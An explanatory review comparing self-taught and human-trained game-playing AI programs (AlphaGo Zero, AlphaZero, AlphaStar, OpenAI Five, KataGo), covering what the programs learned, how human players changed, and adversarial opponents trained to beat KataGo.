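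Only TD-Gammon's experimental networks, which took only the bare board as input, learned with no human knowledge, although people often say this of the program as a whole. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that version 1.0 and all later versions used Neurogammon's features. None of these versions trained on expert moves. The features seem to have helped a lot, although the network that scored 73% was also larger and had trained for longer. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. Version 2.1, which also looked two moves ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

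Tesauro also warned that backgammon might be unusually well suited to self-play. The dice take the program into varied positions and help bring even randomly played games to an end. Without dice, a program could settle into a narrow style that works only against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go.

### AlphaGo Zero's human-trained twin

Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero varied its self-play games by randomizing early moves and adding noise to its search. To test whether self-play was still better than imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture on human games from the KGS online server. This second network learned to predict the human player's move and the winner of the game.

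The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. It chose the same move as the human in 60.4% of positions from KGS games it had not trained on, a record at the time. On a separate set of professional games, it matched 54.3% of moves, while AlphaGo Zero's network matched 49.0% after three days of training. The human-trained network also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up far stronger.

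So the network that was worse at predicting human moves was much better at winning. It was also better at predicting who would win professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against the twin's 0.207. (One sentence in the paper credits the twin with the better predictions of results, but the table of errors shows the opposite.)

This is the clearest comparison in Go because the two networks had the same architecture, but their training differed in more than who played the games. The network trained on human games learned to predict the single move the human made in each position, while AlphaGo Zero learned from its search's probabilities for every move. The human games were a fixed collection, mostly by amateurs, while the self-play games improved as the program did. These differences are advantages of self-play, but they mean the result can't be attributed to human bias alone.

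The twin was also trained only by imitation. Its defeat supports the weaker claim that imitation alone doesn't take a system much beyond the people it imitates. The stronger claim is that human examples hold a system back even when reinforcement learning follows. Testing the stronger claim would require giving the same reinforcement learning to two copies of the same program, one already trained by imitation and the other starting from random parameters.

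### AlphaGo Zero against earlier versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo Zero's two best-known matches were against programs that had learned from both imitating human games and self-play. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Each side had two hours of thinking time, as in the match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs across many machines.

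AlphaGo Lee used an older network architecture. In another experiment, Silver and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by training four networks on the same two million self-play games, varying only the architecture. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual one, in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

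If the two gains add up, they come to about 1,200 points. With a gap that large, the stronger program should win about 999 games in 1,000. The new architecture could therefore have produced a score of 100–0 even if AlphaGo Zero had gained nothing by leaving out human games.

AlphaGo Master is a better comparison, because it had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858.

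But Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in three ways. It started by imitating human games, its network received handcrafted features, and its search used rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. Any of these could have held it back. The human games may even have helped Master, but less than the rollouts or features hurt it. The match does show that a program without any of the three can be stronger than Master, which is what the AlphaGo Zero team most wanted to demonstrate.

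### AlphaZero against Stockfish and Elmo

In chess and shogi, AlphaZero's opponents were programs with a great deal of hand-built knowledge. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported three matches of 100 games each:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

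Twenty-five of AlphaZero's 28 chess wins came in the 50 games it played as White, the side that moves first. It also played 1,200 games against Stockfish, 100 from each of 12 popular human openings, and won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

The conditions of the chess match drew a lot of criticism, including from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers. Each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish was designed to save time on easy moves and spend it on critical ones. Stockfish ran 64 search threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions already analysed, which critics considered far too little. The version used was about a year old and played without an opening book. AlphaZero ran on four specialized processors (TPUs).

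Silver, Hubert and colleagues dealt with most of these objections in their 2018 paper. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. In shogi, it won about 91% of its games against Elmo.

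The critics were right to question the size of AlphaZero's margin. Its 2017 chess score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and its 2018 score, under fairer conditions, to about 50. If they expected the lead to disappear under those conditions, they were wrong. The hardware still can't be matched exactly because the programs work so differently. In 2017, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

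AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish are weak evidence about the value of human demonstrations, because Stockfish had not learned by imitating expert moves. The matches compared AlphaZero's learned evaluation and Monte Carlo search with Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation and alpha-beta search. AlphaZero's victory is good evidence that a program can learn better chess knowledge than people had been able to write down.

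### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. A game involves thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which relied heavily on human games.

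AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained by imitation. The team also often rewarded AlphaStar for following summaries of strategy from human games, such as the first 20 buildings and units a player made. The final program ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server.

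The researchers tested each of these uses of human data in a simplified setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a program that never acts scores 0:

| Training or program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| "Very easy" program supplied with the game | 418 |
| "Elite" program supplied with the game | 603 |
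| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning from a random start produced a player far weaker than the easiest program supplied with the game. Starting from imitation of human play made the player much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points until the team introduced the penalty. Human data therefore helped throughout training, not just at the start.

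Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might be better, but the program has to follow a precise sequence of steps to build them and then learn to use them. Random changes to its usual play will almost never complete that sequence, and building aircraft without knowing how to use them makes the program lose more often. Human games contain complete examples of such strategies, and the penalty keeps the program from abandoning them too early.

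This problem affected AlphaZero less, because its search tried out alternatives before each move and the training target improved as soon as one of them looked better. AlphaStar had no such search, so it had to discover long plans by playing them.

The experiment is close to the one missing from Go, because it applies reinforcement learning both to a network trained to imitate humans and to one that starts with random weights. The human examples helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether StarCraft II requires them, because the test runs were limited to 10 billion steps. The researchers had also chosen the parts of the network based on how well they worked in supervised learning, which may have disadvantaged the version without human data.

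OpenAI Five is a counterexample. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained it by self-play from random parameters, without any human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight each other, and each player controls a character called a hero and sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions in a typical game and had to plan over long periods, much as AlphaStar did.

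In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, it won about 99%.

OpenAI Five did without demonstrations, but people gave it help of other kinds:

- Rules written by people determined the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities.
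- The reward included signals for events such as collecting resources and heroes dying, which the team had chosen from its own knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues say that these signals were important for successful training.
- The game was restricted to 17 of its 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once.

People supplied much of the early plan for both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. AlphaStar received rewards for following build orders from recorded human games, while OpenAI Five followed coded scripts for its purchases. OpenAI Five's extra rewards gave it frequent feedback during matches that lasted about 45 minutes, which may partly explain why it could learn from a random start. OpenAI did not train a version on human games, so nobody knows whether learning from them would have been faster or slower.

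Training OpenAI Five also took a very large amount of computation, about 770 petaflop/s-days over 180 days of training spread across ten months. One petaflop/s-day is a day of calculation at a million billion operations per second. OpenAI Five is good evidence that human demonstrations aren't essential even in long games with hidden information, but much weaker evidence that self-play can replace them without so much computation.

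### When imitators outplay the people they imitate

The experiments so far leave open how firm the ceiling on imitation is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training models only on chess games between fairly weak players. They took the games from the online server Lichess and removed any with a player rated above a chosen limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Each model learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the board or the rules, and without reinforcement learning or search.

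The researchers then measured each model's strength over 300 games against Stockfish at three of its lower levels. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of roughly 1,500. This put the 1,000 model about 450 to 500 points above the best players in its training data, a lead that would win more than 90% of games on the Elo scale. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

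The two successful models surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's moves are, and AlphaGo Zero's training uses the same kind of setting. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always picks the move with the highest predicted probability.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. A model trained on all three learns the average:

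| | Best move | Mistake X | Mistake Y | Mistake Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds in general if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, because the model's expected score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best of them. At a temperature near zero, choosing a move works like taking a vote among the players. The best move wins because more players agree on it than on any single mistake.

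The vote removes errors that differ from player to player or occur at random, but it strengthens errors that most players share. If all three players had favoured mistake X, the model would have learned to play the best move 40% of the time and X 60% of the time. At a low temperature it would then always play X and do worse than any of the players.

The researchers found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, which may explain why the third model failed to improve. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a 1,500 player who makes additional random errors, but that random errors alone don't account for the difference between a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. The measurement fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers had to leave out most positions after the opening, which occur only once in the data.

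Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. For the model with a limit of 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, where it could exceed 5 percentage points. This is consistent with the vote mainly preventing occasional blunders, since a single blunder can lose an otherwise well-played game.

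A model trained by imitation can therefore outplay every individual it learned from, as long as their mistakes are different enough. However, the researchers say this effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. In their experiment, every good move was already common in the data.

Networks trained to imitate experts also often play much worse than those experts. The last stage of training for AlphaStar's imitation network used 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 on StarCraft's own scale, but the network reached a rating of only 3,699. The reason may be the one Tesauro gave for backgammon, that small errors lead the network into situations that rarely came up in the experts' games, and it has not learned to recover from them.

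### How much computation domain knowledge saves

Even if self-play eventually produces a stronger player, human knowledge may speed up its learning. The best measurements of this come from KataGo, an open-source Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) and designed to learn with far less computation than AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games.

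KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs), or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo used about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one improvement at a time and trained the program again for about two days. The table shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each one:

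| Improvement | Type | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick searches with full ones | General | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then removing the bad ones from the training target | General | 1.25 times |
| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | General | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Specific to Go | 1.65 times |
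| Go features in the input and small rules for ending games | Specific to Go | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, the four general improvements save a factor of about 3.6, and the two specific to Go save about 2.6. Knowledge of Go therefore helped, but general improvements to the method accounted for more of the gain. These figures are approximate, and together they explain a saving of only about 9 times. Wu attributes the rest partly to improvements that become more valuable in longer runs and partly to differences in software and hardware.

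Predicting ownership helps because the result of a game is a crude signal. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner of the board, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. When the network also has to predict who will own each point, its largest errors will be in that corner, and training corrects them directly. Adding this target requires knowing that territory decides the game, but the rules of Go already specify that, so no expert moves or strategic advice are needed.

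The Go features in the input are closer to expert knowledge. They include the number of empty points next to a group of stones and whether a ladder would capture it. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders from its own games. It learned them late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues because human beginners learn them early.

Wu did not test whether starting from human games shortens training, but the AlphaGo Zero experiment gives a rough idea. AlphaGo Zero needed less than a day of self-play to catch up with a matching network trained on human games, so starting from that network would probably have saved no more than about a day. That is a large part of a three-day run but very little of a 40-day one. In StarCraft II, by contrast, the version without human data did not come close to catching up during its training.

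*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's original training run needed 513 GPU-days to surpass ELF OpenGo and another reproduction called Leela Zero. KataGo's latest networks at the time had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days.

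## What the self-taught players knew and what people learned from them

A program can win because it has learned something people don't know about a game, or because it applies ordinary knowledge faster and with fewer mistakes. Match results can't show which explanation is right. Google DeepMind (2026) writes that AlphaZero found "interesting new strategies" in chess, although people had already analysed the game heavily with computers. To test claims like this, researchers have examined the moves the programs preferred, the activity inside AlphaZero's network, and how professionals played before and after the programs appeared.

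### Standard openings and new ones

Go players learn joseki, standard sequences of moves for contesting a corner of the board. Silver and colleagues tracked how often AlphaGo Zero played them during its three-day training run. After three hours it mostly tried to capture stones, as human beginners do. At 10 hours its most frequent corner sequence contained a weak move. By 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which begins with a stone placed deep inside the opponent's corner and is also common in professional games. Later it played a previously unknown variation more often.

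The team also recorded when five human joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games. These first appearances are weaker evidence than the frequencies, because a short sequence can occur by accident in 4.9 million games.

AlphaGo Zero learned in a different order from people, picking up harder ideas about influence and territory long before it understood ladders. Ladders probably took so long because it had to work out from the results of games that a fight in one corner could depend on a stone in the opposite one. A teacher can quickly explain to a person that a ladder's result depends on whose stones lie in its path across the board.

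A program trained on human games can still make surprising moves. The most famous one, move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, came from a version of AlphaGo that had first learned to imitate people. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

Silver and colleagues examined the 12 most popular human chess openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 by itself and played each of them frequently during training. Some of these openings are only two moves long, so a program that starts with random moves is bound to find them. AlphaZero also kept playing them once it could tell good moves from bad, which is more informative.

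*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compares the program's first moves with five centuries of human games. It measures variety by entropy, which is 4.32 bits when all 20 possible first moves are equally likely. AlphaZero's network began at that level and fell to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human play became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when almost everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

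The reason for the difference is unclear. McGrath and colleagues point out that the human records come from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's records include games from early in its training, when it was still a beginner. AlphaZero's training also added noise to encourage exploration, so some of the remaining variety may not reflect its evaluation of the moves.

Separate training runs did not always agree, either. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good, four runs gave these probabilities:

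| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Together, the four runs support the human view that neither reply in this opening is clearly better. Someone who had studied only one run might have concluded that AlphaZero had settled the old argument over which to play.

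### Finding human concepts in the network

A program can play like a person without representing a position the way a person does. McGrath and colleagues therefore used linear probes to examine AlphaZero's network. Each layer turns a position into a long list of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a human concept from them.

The researchers first expressed each concept as a number. This is easy for some concepts. Having both bishops, for example, counts as 1 and anything else as 0. For others they used parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as its scores for king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They also programmed 116 concepts of their own.

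For a concept with value c and activations z, the probe computes w · z + b, where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimize:

(w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

The method averages the squared error over up to 100,000 positions from human games. The term ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and λ sets how strongly the method favours probes that use few activations. Yes-or-no concepts use a similar formula that outputs a probability. AlphaZero's parameters stay fixed while each probe is fitted. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 further positions and repeated the process for every layer at many points in AlphaZero's training.

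Probes on the raw board and on an untrained network generally did badly. This matters because the board already contains everything needed to calculate a concept, and a powerful enough probe could do the calculation itself. A linear probe is too simple to do that, so if it succeeds on a trained network, the network has probably done most of the calculation.

Accuracy stayed low for many concepts until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's value for a position from human concepts, to see which ones its judgement depended on. The combined results give a rough timeline for a run of a million steps:

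| Training steps | Change in AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the pieces each side has) and space begin to affect the value |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to affect it |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of the importance of material |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network rapidly adopts standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess books |

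Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. In later versions he mainly noticed better evaluation of king safety and of which attacks would succeed. His account matches the probes' results well, though it is one expert's opinion.

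A successful probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe of AlphaZero's early layers could predict Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns how combinations of pieces work together. A probe of the final shared layer could not, and the score had almost no influence on AlphaZero's value estimate.

Where a probe disagrees with Stockfish, AlphaZero isn't necessarily wrong. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 positions where the probe's prediction was much too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, so its evaluation function can ignore them. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange.

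Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to test. In AlphaZero, probe accuracy usually stopped improving about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers were choosing moves or computing something the researchers hadn't tested for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers.

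### Searching for concepts that people lack

The later layers are therefore a natural place to look for knowledge that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched them without choosing the concepts in advance (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, first released in 2023). They represented a concept as a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer. The product v · z, where z is the layer's activations for a position, measures how strongly the concept is present in that position.

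AlphaZero's tree search supplied the examples. From a given position, it produces a preferred line of play and worse alternatives. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for the vector that solves:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ holds those from the worse line. A useful solution can't be the all-zero vector, which satisfies the condition without describing anything. Suppose a layer had three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on the preferred line and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 on the worse one. A positive weight on the first activation is enough to tell the lines apart, so the method would leave the other two weights at zero.

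This is a convex optimization problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best among its neighbours. Many different vectors would still fit one pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added worse lines that branched off later in the sequence. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also chose layers where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for example, there were 8,269 such directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

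Most of the resulting vectors were useless because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers removed these with two filters.

One filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. Each student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. Students improved much more than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement did not come only from having a stronger teacher. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

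The other filter tested for novelty. From AlphaZero's games, the researchers calculated a set of basic patterns of activation, and they did the same for human games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector by adding together k patterns from one set or the other:

novelty = (error using human patterns) − (error using AlphaZero's patterns)

A concept passed if this number was positive for every k tested. This requirement removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

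The novelty score compares a concept with the games grandmasters have played, which don't show everything they know. An idea that players understood but considered too risky to play could still count as new.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four top grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved a new set. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

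| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

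In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still have the better position. With Black's pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players know every element of the plan, but the combination goes against their usual habits. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

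The scores are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which would make the gain much less certain.

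The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might have learned only to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players this experienced already look for unusual ideas. The second set of puzzles could also have been easier by chance, despite random allocation. A better experiment would give other grandmasters the same amount of practice with unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers made this comparison for their student networks but not for the grandmasters, whose time was scarce.

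The researchers also did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or won more games with them. They call the study a proof of concept.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Far more data are available on how professional Go players changed, though it comes from ordinary games instead of an experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They judged the moves with KataGo, the open-source program that learned from self-play:

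decision quality = 100 − (KataGo's chance of winning after its own best move − its chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the human's move 52%, the decision scores 97.

Decision quality had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and afterwards it rose sharply. Players also left known sequences earlier. The researchers identified the move in each game that first produced a sequence not found in any earlier game, and compared the quality of these novel moves with the rest. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of winning chance, relative to ordinary moves before AI:

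| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, players who left a known sequence usually played a worse move, but afterwards novel moves were almost as good as ordinary ones. A gain of 0.6 points per move is small, but it adds up over the 30 or so moves each player makes in the first 60.

An obvious explanation is that professionals memorized KataGo's moves or those of similar programs. They surely memorized some, but Shin and colleagues present several results that memorization can't easily explain:

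- Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice.
- It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- It rose for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices.
- Novelty still increased when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record of known play.

These tests make pure copying unlikely. They don't rule out a looser kind of imitation, in which players learn an AI program's general style and apply it to new positions, though most players would probably call that learning.

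The scores may also be inflated because KataGo is both the judge and one of the programs that players study. Players who copied its habits, including any bad ones, would score higher whether or not they played better. This probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement, because KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its judgement is usually better than theirs. However, it does have blind spots, which its own scores can't reveal.

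The timing could also be a coincidence, since other things changed in professional Go after 2016. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe two relevant studies. In one, the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. In the other, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to such programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Military service may have affected their practice in other ways, but this comparison is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement. It is less certain whether novelty was part of the cause, and Shin and colleagues leave that question open.

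More recent work suggests that the effect on openings was limited. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, classified 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change returned to its earlier level within a few years, and no new family of openings appeared. Japanese professionals had changed opening play far more in the 1930s, when they abandoned patterns that had lasted for centuries.

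Beheim's results are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because players can keep the same first two moves and still play the next 50 differently. Beheim's results also suggest that people had already found most of the good ways to start a game. Brinkmann and colleagues mention related evidence from 300 years of matches. Human players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero long before such programs existed, although agreement rose much faster after 2017.

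Some professionals now study with these programs every day. Live in the Future reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, links his rise to KataGo's improvement around 2020. His moves match the AI's choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. The figures don't show how much he learned from KataGo, since a stronger player would agree with it more often even without studying it.

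### Chess players and chess engines

AlphaZero seems to have changed human chess less than AlphaGo and its successors changed Go. Beheim notes that young chess players improved noticeably in the years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but later advances, including AlphaZero, had no clear disruptive effect. One likely reason is that chess professionals had already been training with superhuman programs for many years, whereas Go players had none before 2016.

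The effect on chess programs is easier to see. Stockfish's developers had long relied on an evaluation function that people wrote and tuned. In September 2020 they released Stockfish 12, which added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design that Yu Nasu introduced for shogi in 2018. AlphaZero's large network would be far too slow for Stockfish, which examines millions of positions per second on ordinary processors. An NNUE is much smaller, and it saves time by storing the totals from its first layer. Because a chess move changes only a few squares, the program can adjust these totals instead of recalculating them from scratch.

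Stockfish still differed from AlphaZero because it kept its alpha-beta search. Its first networks learned to predict the scores Stockfish reached by searching ahead with its handcrafted evaluation. Like AlphaZero's network, they learned from search results, but human chess knowledge had shaped those scores and so still influenced the networks.

The developers also trained later networks on large numbers of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reimplements AlphaZero's method and learns from its own games. Knowledge that one program had gained from self-play could therefore improve another program with a different kind of search. In February 2024 the developers released Stockfish 16.1, the first version with no handcrafted evaluation. It is hard to say how much of Stockfish's progress came from the Leela data, because the developers were improving the network's design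 and the search at the same time.

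## Tests that exposed weaknesses in self-taught players

Professionals study with KataGo, and researchers use it to judge human moves, because it usually plays far better than any person. But a program that learns from self-play trains only with copies of itself. It gets no practice in positions that its own play doesn't lead to, and in a cooperative game it never has a partner with different habits. Researchers have looked for the first problem by training opponents to beat KataGo, and for the second by pairing self-taught programs with partners they hadn't trained with.

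### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo. The method was close to AlphaZero's, with random starting parameters and a tree search, but the adversary played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn, and it trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that would work against KataGo, even if they would fail against good play.

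The team first matched the adversary against an early version of KataGo so that it would not play a long series of games it had no chance of winning. They moved on to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and finally gave KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of the games, although its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% just before the end. After the team added a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

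They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. This table shows the new adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule. A visit is one step of the search, like a simulation in AlphaZero:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
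| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped KataGo, but when the team gave it a billion visits on each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, it still chose a losing move every time. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

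### The encircled group

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, which is an empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a closed loop. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere until they can't escape. It often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture.

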